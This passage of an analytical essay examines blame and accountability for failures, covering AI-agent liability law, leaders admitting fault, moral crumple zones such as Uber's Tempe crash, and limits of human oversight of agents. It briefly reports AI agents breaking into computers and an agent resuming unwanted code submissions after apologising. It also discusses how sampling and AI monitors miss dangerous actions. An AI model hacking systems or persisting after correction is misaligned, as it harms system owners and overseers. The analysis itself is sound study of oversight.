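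Developers have a serious argument against being blamed for everything their agents do. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter of METR told the senators that agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Engineers also don't write a model's behaviour line by line. One engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that a team can trace a problem in ordinary software to, say, line 300 of a particular file, but can rarely do this with AI systems because they are probabilistic. The threat of punishment could not have led a developer to prevent an agent's act that the developer could not have foreseen.

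A developer can be blamed for an agent's act without having foreseen exactly what the agent would do. A person who keeps a tiger can predict that it may bite someone, even without knowing whom, and many legal systems make the keeper pay for the injury. Once an agent has broken into one company's computers, another break-in is foreseeable in the same way. A developer that cannot watch everything an agent does can still limit its access or decide not to run it. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence when an incident is the first of its kind, but it weakens as similar incidents recur.

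California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer can still argue, for example, that no reasonable developer would have expected the system to act as it did. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. Moffatt's case would have had the same outcome under AB 316, but in harder cases much of the dispute will move to foreseeability.

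Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to go further. The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was written with human intruders in mind, and most of its offences require someone to enter a computer knowingly or intentionally. It fits badly when an agent breaks in and no person meant it to. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out what their AI Agent Accountability Act would change:

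- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

The words "had reason to know" matter because developers who were liable only for dangers they knew about would have a reason not to test for them. The criminal penalties would also make other ways of escaping blame harder, because a prosecutor can charge an executive who has left the company, and executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to insurers or customers. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would face prison if they did not develop the technology responsibly. Prosecutors would still have to prove what a particular person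 knew or should have known, which is where the case against the Robodebt officials failed.

It is less clear whose recklessness would count for operators. In MeriTalk's summary the agent acts recklessly, while Hawley's newspaper article refers to users who deploy an agent recklessly. Hawley's version is easier to apply. A court can decide whether a person took an unreasonable risk, but deciding whether software did would bring back the questions about machine responsibility that the bill should avoid. The bill also deals only with hacking, so it would not cover an agent that gave dangerous medical advice or helped someone commit fraud.

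The senators introduced the bill at the start of October 2026 (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), so the bill may well not pass.

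The writer Andy Masley argues that software is easier to hold to account than people, because its makers can alter it directly. A manager can warn or dismiss an employee who lies, but cannot edit the employee's character, and the replacement may lie too. When developers correct a model, they can correct every copy of it. Facial-analysis software improved quickly after the first audit, and it would have been remarkable for thousands of human employees to improve as fast.

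This is an advantage when engineers can find the fault and check the repair. Both are harder when nobody can trace an agent's behaviour to a particular cause, since retraining may remove the behaviour in tests but not everywhere else. The OpenClaw agent apologised but went straight back to submitting code to other projects.

Altering a model repairs a fault after a failure, but accountability has to influence someone before the failure. Somebody must decide to look for the fault, pay for the work and delay the product while engineers do it. If that person can leave, pass on the loss or blame the machine, they have no extra reason to change the software just because changing it is easy. Masley's argument does show that a developer has fewer excuses than an employer, because a developer that can correct a known fault in every copy has much more control over what happens next.

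## Accepting blame to reduce its cost

People who run powerful systems can also stay in their jobs after a failure and say publicly that it was their fault. This can reduce the penalty, though it does not always. Many angry people mainly want somebody to answer for the failure, and their anger may fade once somebody has. An admission makes the speaker look honest and in charge. It can end the search for causes, because journalists who have a culprit have less reason to ask who designed the system or ignored the warnings. *Stories of Crises, Causes, and Culprits* points out that the terms of reference of any later inquiry may leave out some people and subjects. A leader who has accepted blame and kept the job may help to write those terms. An admission also shifts attention to the repair, which the person in charge is best placed to discuss.

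Suppose that accepting blame removes a share *a* of the sanction. Leaving out other forms of escape, the deterrence condition becomes:

care pays when p × s × (1 − a) ≥ g

In the earlier example, neglect saved a company $10 million, the chance of detection was 20%, and a $50 million sanction was just enough to deter it. If accepting blame cuts the sanction by 40%, the company expects to lose only $6 million, so neglect is profitable. Deterrence would then require an initial sanction of about $83 million, or about $167 million if the company also had an even chance of escaping the sanction in some other way. The 40% is only an illustration, but a company that expects any such reduction has less reason to take care.

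### Kennedy after the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, backed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, but failed within days. President Kennedy had inherited the plan from Eisenhower but had approved it himself. When a reporter asked him about the invasion at a press conference, Kennedy took the blame but declined to discuss the details. He said, "I am the responsible officer of the government", according to the copy of his answer on the blog Fabius Maximus (2010), and gave this as proof that he was not declining in order to hide from responsibility.

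Kennedy's approval rating rose from 78% just before the Bay of Pigs invasion to 83% afterwards, according to Gallup (2016), and 61% of Americans approved of how he had handled it. The New Republic reports that he joked, "The worse I do, the more popular I get."

Americans often rally behind a president in an international crisis, and this could explain the whole rise in Kennedy's rating even if his admission had no effect. Gallup reported in a headline at the time that the public was rallying behind him, and Time magazine explained the rise in the same way. His rating fell to 71% by July and climbed back to 79% by the following March, during the crisis over Berlin, when he had no comparable mistake to admit. The polls show only that the admission did not ruin him, which is less than people usually claim.

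Others faced worse consequences than Kennedy. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, left that November, and Richard Bissell, who had run the operation, left in February 1962. The New Republic credits Kennedy with learning to weigh the drawbacks of military intervention more fully after the operation, but his administration soon began Operation Mongoose, a secret programme to destabilise and overthrow the Cuban government.

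### Experiments on admitting and denying

Experiments can separate the effect of an admission from that of the crisis around it, because researchers randomly vary what the official says. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, asked Americans to judge mayors and governors after invented disasters. In one scenario, a bridge collapsed at rush hour although state officials had known for years that it was in poor condition. Some participants read that the governor accepted blame, some that he blamed the transport department, and some that he did neither. In every version, he made the same pledge to inspect and repair the state's bridges (the wording is in the article's *Supplemental Information*).

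Officials who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting blame either did not change their support or lowered it. Miller and Reeves found the same pattern when they varied the official's party and the severity of the disaster, which in the bridge scenario ranged from several injuries to 20 deaths. Participants seem to have supported officials who accepted blame mainly because they saw doing so as a sign of strong leadership.

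The most worrying result for deterrence is that the governor who accepted blame came out ahead even though he gave up nothing and made the same pledge as the others. But participants read only a short description, and no opponent replied to the governor or asked what he had known, as opponents would after a real admission.

Earlier experiments by the political scientist Kathleen McGraw point to the same conclusion. *Managing Blame* (McGraw, 1991) compared excuses, in which a politician plays down his responsibility, with justifications, in which he defends the decision. *Passing the Buck in Congress* (Doherty and Harbridge Yong, 2017) summarises one of her main findings, that officials lost support when they tried to spread responsibility for a controversial decision to colleagues or superiors.

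In Doherty and Harbridge Yong's own three experiments, however, members of Congress who blamed others for a failure to pass legislation lost support only among voters of the opposing party, who were unlikely to vote for them anyway. This is probably because a member of Congress shares power with hundreds of other people, while a governor is the obvious person to blame for a state's bridges. If so, naming a responsible person in advance makes it harder for them to shift the blame, but it may also make them more inclined to offer an admission that does them little harm.

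### Why people admit mistakes more readily than lies

An admission works differently when the failure involves dishonesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The interviewer said that the accountant's former employer had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Half the videos had her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and the other half of doing it on purpose. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

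An apology generally repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people do not take one bad performance as proof of incompetence, since capable people have bad days, so an apology confirms little and promises improvement. One dishonest act does seem to them to prove that someone is dishonest, and later honesty will not easily disprove it, so an apology confirms the accusation and does little to restore trust.

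In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. When the ruling found her guilty, she generally kept more trust if she had apologised than if she had lied. But when the accusation was about integrity, she fared almost as well on most measures after lying as after apologising. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that saying nothing is not a good alternative either, because someone who stays silent neither disputes guilt nor promises to do better.

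The participants were students judging a stranger on video, and neither response restored their trust completely. Still, the accountant had filed the same incorrect return in every version, so their trust depended on whether they saw the error as ignorance or dishonesty. This gives anyone who accepts blame for a real failure a reason to describe it as a mistake. A company that knowingly skipped a safety test to save money would do better to apologise for a lapse in its procedures than to admit why it skipped the test. Accepting blame therefore helps the company most when nobody can tell whether the failure was a mistake or a choice.

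### Two examination failures

Politicians did not accept blame early in two British exam scandals, which is surprising if accepting it is such a good strategy. In Scotland in 2000, about 16,700 school-leavers had missing or incomplete exam results. In England in 2002, examiners had wrongly changed some grade boundaries, and 1,945 candidates later received higher grades in the exams that decide university places. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) followed newspaper coverage of each scandal for about 100 days and scored how much blame each day's stories contained.

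One hypothesis in *Testing times* (2009) was that officials would retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and only then accepting responsibility. The actual sequence was messier, partly because ministers announced inquiries almost at once. But ministers made full admissions only after trying other responses, 14 days into the Scottish scandal and 18 days into the English one. The published version describes the hypothesis as "partially upheld".

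Hood and colleagues then tested whether each response changed the next day's level of blame, allowing for blame's tendency to persist. In Scotland, none of the ministers' responses made a detectable difference. In England, blame rose after the education secretary, Estelle Morris, denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry. It fell after five of her later responses, four of which included practical remedies, such as an inquiry, regrading and help for universities. Her resignation on day 71, in which she accepted full responsibility, had no significant effect.

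The remedies seem to have reduced blame even though Morris was still denying that she had interfered. Students and parents may have cared more about university places than about who was at fault. The evidence comes from only two scandals, and a measure of the next day's coverage would miss slower effects of a resignation. Still, the evidence suggests that the survey experiments overstate how much an admission reduces blame by itself. Real ministers also have opponents and lawyers who will use an admission against them, which may be why they admit fault so late.

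### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax office treated many small mistakes as fraud. A parent who missed a signature or paid slightly too little of her own share might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The tax office also used software to choose which claims to check, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts.

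Mark Rutte, the prime minister, and his whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. This was about as complete an acceptance of blame as a government can offer, but it did him very little political harm. An election was already due in two months, and Rutte's party won 34 of the 150 seats in parliament, one more than before. The cabinet stayed on as a caretaker government until January 2022, when a new one took office with the same prime minister and the same four parties. Rutte remained prime minister until July 2024 and became head of NATO that October.

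The election took place during the pandemic, which may have distracted voters. Eric Wiebes, a minister who had once overseen the tax office, did leave the cabinet immediately, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, had given up the leadership of the Labour Party the day before. The four governing parties shared the blame so evenly that none could easily use it against the others.

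The resignation also made parliament's strongest sanction ineffective. Members were due to debate the committee's report the following week, but could hardly threaten to bring down a cabinet that had already resigned. The public prosecutor had decided earlier that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. The Dutch data protection authority did fine the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, but taxpayers paid the fine.

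The political consequences for the cabinet were over long before the families received their compensation. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. Nearly 70,000 parents eventually applied, far more than the government had planned for, and it recognised more than half of them as victims. Officials missed their legal deadlines so often that many parents went to court just to get a decision, and in 2025 many families were still waiting for a final settlement. Working out what each family had lost was slow, so the delays do not show bad faith.

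Some things did change. Since July 2021, ministers have had to publish civil servants' advice along with the papers they send to parliament, which makes it harder to hide warnings. The state also stopped treating the parents as suspects. Yet the government had promised the compensation before it resigned, and it could have published the advice without resigning. The people who exposed the scandal, including journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament, probably helped the families more than the resignation did.

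### When an admission does some good

An admission can still be worth a lower penalty. It settles disputed facts, so victims do not have to prove them, and it can lead to compensation. It also sets a standard for the next failure, because an organisation that has called something unacceptable cannot easily defend it as normal later.

John Braithwaite, who interviewed executives with Brent Fisse about corporate scandals, developed the best-known version of this argument in his 1989 book *Crime, Shame and Reintegration*. He distinguishes stigmatising from reintegrative shaming. Stigmatising shaming means treating the offender as a bad person, who then has little to gain by behaving better and may seek out others who reject the rules. Reintegrative shaming means condemning the act while treating the offender with respect, and taking them back once they have accepted that they did wrong. On this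 view, reducing the sanction after an honest admission is part of holding someone accountable.

Toni Makkai and Braithwaite tested the idea on Australian nursing homes in 1994. Homes complied better with the rules after visits from inspectors who expressed clear disapproval but treated managers with respect. Compliance got worse after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers or who were merely understanding. The researchers did not assign inspectors at random, so the homes may have differed in other ways.

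Experiments in Canberra in the late 1990s randomly assigned offenders to court or to a meeting with their victims and families. Among violent offenders under 30, the meetings cut offending by about 38 crimes a year per 100 offenders compared with court. Among drunk drivers, the meetings did no better than court and possibly slightly worse.

The most relevant evidence for powerful organisations comes from hospitals. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors, investigating them, apologising if the care was poor, and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000.

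That study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. In 2018 Kachalia and colleagues compared Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar programme with others that had not. Claims and costs improved at some hospitals with the programme and did not get worse at the rest. The safest conclusion is that hospitals can admit errors without the surge in lawsuits their lawyers tend to fear.

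An apology without the rest of the programme seems to do less. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws made lawsuits against non-surgeons more likely and had little effect on lawsuits against surgeons. One plausible reason is that the apology alerted patients to an error but offered them nothing for it.

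A smaller sanction for each error need not weaken deterrence if patients learn about more errors. Suppose a disclosure programme cuts the sanction from $50 million to $30 million but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in three. The expected sanction is still $10 million. However, a hospital that decided case by case would stay silent, because a certain loss of $30 million is worse than a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million. The hospital therefore has to promise disclosure before an error happens, and someone has to be able to check that it keeps the promise.

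### Telling costly acceptance from cheap acceptance

Accepting blame does not weaken deterrence if it costs the responsible party as much as it saves. If acceptance earns a 40% discount on a $50 million sanction, it would have to cost the company $20 million. A purely self-interested company would have no reason to volunteer for that, so a forum should be suspicious of any acceptance whose terms the responsible party has chosen alone. Four tests help to show what an admission cost.

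The simplest test is whether the person lost pay or a post that they would otherwise have kept. Estelle Morris gave up one of the most important jobs in the British government. Rutte resigned two months before his term was due to end and stayed on as caretaker for those months. A company's chief executive who forfeited a bonus or unvested shares would meet the test, but one who resigned just before a planned retirement would not.

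A leader who keeps the job may still give up some control, for example by letting an outsider approve or stop the next project. This matters because the next failure depends on who makes the decisions. Kennedy kept full control over secret operations against Cuba and used it within months. A company that apologises for an unsafe product and lets an independent engineer block the next one gives up much more control than one that only promises to listen to its engineers.

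Commitments are worth more when somebody else can enforce them. A court can enforce a promise to pay a stated sum by a stated date, but not a promise to "do better". The Dutch government's commitment of €30,000 became enforceable once parliament put it into law, and parents could take the tax office to court when it missed the legal deadlines.

Releasing the evidence is probably the hardest of the four to fake. Kennedy accepted responsibility but declined to discuss what had gone wrong, and his inquiry's report remained secret for years. An official who apologizes and releases her emails lets others check whether she really made a mistake, and they may find something worse than she admitted. She is unlikely to take that risk if she apologized to end the questions.

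## Accepting blame without control of the system

An executive can accept blame, give up her bonus and release her emails, and the system she is responsible for may still fail again. Blame changes how hard people try, but trying harder prevents a failure only if they can see what the system is doing, understand that it is going wrong and stop it in time.

The deterrence condition took it for granted that care works. For someone who oversees a system, such as a pilot monitoring an autopilot, the condition needs another term:

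extra care pays when h × d × s ≥ k

Here *h* is the chance that the system starts to do something harmful during her shift, *d* is the amount by which extra care raises her chance of stopping it, *s* is her penalty if she fails to stop it, and *k* is what the extra care costs her. Suppose *h* is 1%, *s* is $100,000 and *k* is $50. Extra care is then worth it to her if it raises her chance of stopping the harm by at least 5 percentage points. If her instruments are so poor that extra care adds only 1 point, the penalty has to be at least $500,000. If extra care adds nothing, no penalty can make it worth taking.

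*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) cites a list of what an effective overseer of an AI system needs. She must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. Blame mainly affects what she wants. It may also strengthen her self-control, though fear can make her lose it. It doesn't help her understand the system or give her the power to intervene.

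### The moral crumple zone

In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over a system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The crash of Air France 447 is one of the main examples in Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019).

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Normally the A330's computers override any control movement that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. That night, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the two junior pilots in the cockpit had to fly without the usual protection against a stall.

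One of the pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the stall warning sounded. The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, and they had enough height to do it. But an Airbus pilot cannot feel the other pilot's control movements, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither realised it. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the measurement as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

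The pilots had working controls and in a narrow sense could have saved the plane, but they lacked a reliable picture of what it was doing and the practice to fly without one. The two junior pilots had flown mostly Airbus planes, where pilots mainly monitor the computers, and skills fade when a machine does the work. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) discusses the crash as part of a wider worry that, as technology advances, people are tempted to build systems their operators cannot understand. Fear of blame could hardly have made the pilots try harder, since their own lives depended on recovering from the stall.

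Other people had more control before the flight. Airbus knew that ice could block the sensors on this model, and the sensors were already being replaced, but this plane still had the old ones. The French investigators listed the crew's mistakes, the crew's training and the cockpit's feedback among the causes, while American news reports led with the pilots.

Elish argues that aviation rules push blame the same way. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then cannot manage the plane, under these rules the autopilot has worked correctly and only the pilot has failed.

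The pilots did make serious mistakes, and they were not the only ones blamed, because Air France and Airbus later stood trial in France for manslaughter. Elish relies on a selection of headlines rather than a systematic count, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her case is strongest on the narrower point that the rules left responsibility with the pilot after much of the control had moved elsewhere.

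During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators had working controls but no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Their managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had not shut the reactor down to fix it. Early headlines blamed human error by the operators.

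Operators are not always blamed for failures they could not control. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks one reason is that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right, operators are most likely to be blamed when a failure is sudden and public, because journalists and officials want to name someone responsible before anyone knows the cause.

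### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment. According to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019), police said she was streaming a television show on her phone until about the time of the crash, which they called "entirely avoidable". She had a far better chance of preventing the death than the Air France pilots had of saving their plane, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible.

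Uber controlled nearly everything else. Its software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that the car detected her but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer drove, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and relied on the driver to intervene. The disabled systems included the Volvo's own, which Elish says would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. In its final report in 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for weak safety assessments and for doing too little about inattentive drivers.

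Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez, the backup driver, very differently. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so its prosecutors sent the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019), a law firm, notes that her office did not explain why. The case then returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

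Uber avoided criminal charges, but it settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. Polk may have had sound legal reasons not to charge the company, since it is hard to prove that a company committed a crime when many people made the relevant decisions. But her letter did not include her reasons, so other developers could not learn from it which of Uber's choices, if any, had come close to a crime.

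Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge". He attributes her distraction to the way people's attention declines when they passively watch a system that nearly always works. This explanation excuses too much, because starting to watch a television show is a choice that the threat of punishment can deter. That threat does much less to keep a driver's mind from wandering after hours of uneventful driving. Uber could have helped with both problems by providing a second person in the car, an alarm, or a camera that detects where the driver is looking.

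A moral crumple zone can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a company with a 20% chance of detection and a $50 million sanction expected to lose $10 million, so it would pay for a $5 million safety feature that prevented the failure. If a blamed operator absorbs 60% of that loss, the company expects to lose only $4 million and saves money by leaving the feature out. The operator may deserve punishment, but punishing them may still make the next failure more likely if it shifts the penalty away from those who could redesign the system.

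### Experiments on people who monitor machines

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects people even when they know the machine is fallible. In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

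The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although they could have seen from the other instruments that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, so taking the aid away would have done more harm than good.

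Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that accountability reduced automation errors in a similar task, but only for students who expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Students who had to answer for their speed, or for how well they kept a symbol on a moving target, made about as many of these errors as students who answered for nothing. This is probably because people put their effort into what they expect to be judged on. An employee who must approve 200 of a machine's decisions a day, and whose manager checks only whether she reached 200, is in much the same position as the students who answered for their speed.

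Other results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. Each group had only about 13 students, so this is weak evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test on professional pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because such pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers looked for this only afterwards, and those pilots may have been more conscientious.

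All these participants had something to check the machine against. The students' gauges were always correct and visible, so a little more effort could prevent an error. Many real overseers have nothing reliable to check against. Htin's example is a hospital that buys an AI system because it detects tumours from patterns too subtle for doctors to see, then asks a doctor to verify its findings. Spending more time on each scan would not enable the doctor to see those patterns.

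In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded from the research that people often can't do what the policies ask, such as overruling an algorithm only when it is wrong. He also argued that such policies do harm, because officials can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public then have a chance to review the plan. This would help show whether an overseer can do the job before anyone is given it, rather than after a failure, when the overseer is blamed.

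### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied whether people feel responsible when an AI system narrows their choices. In their experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The remaining actions included the right one in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

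Among participants overseeing drones, those with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other three groups, whose ratings did not differ detectably. They also felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. But they made the best decisions for protecting the drones in the first nine rounds. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not detectably improve accuracy.

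The paper is inconsistent about whether participants shifted the blame to the AI system. Its abstract says that their judgements of the system did not differ between groups, but its results report a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. The paper found no difference in how responsible participants held the developer. The participants were not professional overseers and nobody suffered from the crashes, so real overseers might feel differently.

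A person offered a single action can only accept or refuse it, which is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call "trivial monitoring". Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route. A driver who chooses from several routes has more influence, and one who works out the journey with the planner step by step has more still. They think this close involvement has the greatest potential for safety, but it also makes responsibility harder to assign, because the final route results from many exchanges between the driver and the machine. A named owner may therefore have the least influence in the simplest roles, where she is easiest to blame.

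Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit their result by offering overseers a choice that makes no practical difference. Participants in their study used the option to reject every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. That option could not have helped the drone, so it gave them little control. An organisation could point to a similar option as proof that its employee was free to refuse.

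Other people may blame the overseer even if she does not blame herself. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports experiments in which 780 people answered questions about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who died. In one version, a nurse had to approve each of the system's decisions. In another, she intervened only when necessary, and in a third, she had no role once the system was running.

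In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse received about as much blame for failing to intervene as for approving the decision. Only removing her from the process made a large difference. Yet a nurse who approves every decision has a definite opportunity to catch the mistake, while one who steps in only when necessary must first notice that something is wrong.

The second experiment, with the other 520 people, also varied the quality of the design. In the better version, the system responded to the reasons that the people involved would consider important, and someone understood its abilities and limits. When the design was worse, participants put more blame on the hospital's IT staff, who had built the system, and on its board, which had commissioned it, but they did not blame the nurse any less. The increases were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of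 the variation in ratings for the IT staff and about 3% for the board.

This is more encouraging for deterrence than the idea of the moral crumple zone would lead us to expect, because blaming the nurse did not protect the board. But the participants had read who did what and what was wrong with the design, whereas newspaper readers in the first days after an accident usually know only who was present. Survey participants can also blame everyone without consequence, but a court or an employer has to decide whom to punish.

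### More actions than anyone can review

Even an overseer who understands each decision and can overrule it may have too many to check. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a widening gap between how fast AI expands an organisation's activities and how fast anyone can govern them. Each additional action by an AI system may cost almost nothing, but reviewing it properly takes a person's time and attention.

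Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, such as changing files or sending payments, and 20 reviewers each check 60 of them. That is one action every eight minutes of an eight-hour day. Together the reviewers cover 12%. The business then grows a hundredfold, to one million actions a day, and the company hires 80 more reviewers:

100 × 60 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.6%

If one action in the million is disastrous and the reviewers pick at random, they have a 0.6% chance of seeing it. A heavier penalty for missing it might make them work through lunch and check 90 actions each, raising the chance to 0.9%. The company would need nearly 16,700 reviewers to check every action at the original pace.

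The Stanford article uses the term "accountability elasticity" for how much an organisation's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows as its operations grow. In the example, actions increased a hundredfold and review only fivefold. The article proposes asking what else would increase if use of a system rose a hundredfold, including whether more people could stop it or investigate a failure. A company could answer this before expanding, while it can still hire people or expand more slowly.

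Organisations can also hide the gap by reviewing everything very fast. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly used a system that let them deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the 100 reviewers in the example could sign off all one million actions in three hours and 20 minutes. Every action would have a named approver who could take the blame, although nobody had really looked at it.

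Reading a small sample is still useful. If 1% of the agents' actions are faulty, a random sample of 6,000 will contain about 60 of them, enough to estimate the error rate fairly accurately and show engineers what is going wrong. But reading the sample will not prevent most of the other 9,940 faulty actions that day.

A company can do much better by having software pick out the suspicious actions. If the software selects 6,000 a day that include 90% of the dangerous ones, the same 100 reviewers will see most of the dangerous actions. Chris Painter of METR told the senators that companies already rely on such monitoring because people often cannot supervise agents in detail. Krishnan also reports Painter's point that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. Checking even one such task properly could take a reviewer much longer than eight minutes. The reviewers' success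 depends largely on the software that chooses what they see. If the software misses a dangerous action, even careful reviewers could not have caught it, and the people who chose and tested the software should answer for the miss.

### Whether overseers can refuse

Defenders of blame can reasonably reply that an overseer who expects to answer for a failure has a reason to demand better instruments, more colleagues or a slower system, and to refuse to sign if she doesn't get them. Blame could then improve the system even though she cannot control it directly. Aviation partly works this way. The US rule that makes the pilot in command responsible for an aircraft also gives the pilot final authority over it, so a captain who distrusts the plane can refuse to take off.

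An overseer who can lose her job for refusing to approve a system is less able to refuse. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the system fails and she takes the blame, which would cost her $500,000. Signing then costs her $10,000 on average. If refusing brings a 30% chance of losing a job worth $100,000 to her, it costs her $30,000 on average, so she signs. The penalty would have to exceed $1.5 million to change her mind. Most employees own less than that, so raising the penalty that high is unlikely to deter them further. Protection from dismissal works better, because she would refuse if her chance of losing the job fell below 10%.

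If an overseer refuses to sign and leaves, the company can look for someone who will. That person may be more confident, need the money more or understand the danger less. Threatening overseers with harsher punishment could therefore fill the post with people who are worse at it, unless an outsider such as a regulator or an insurer learns why the previous overseer left.

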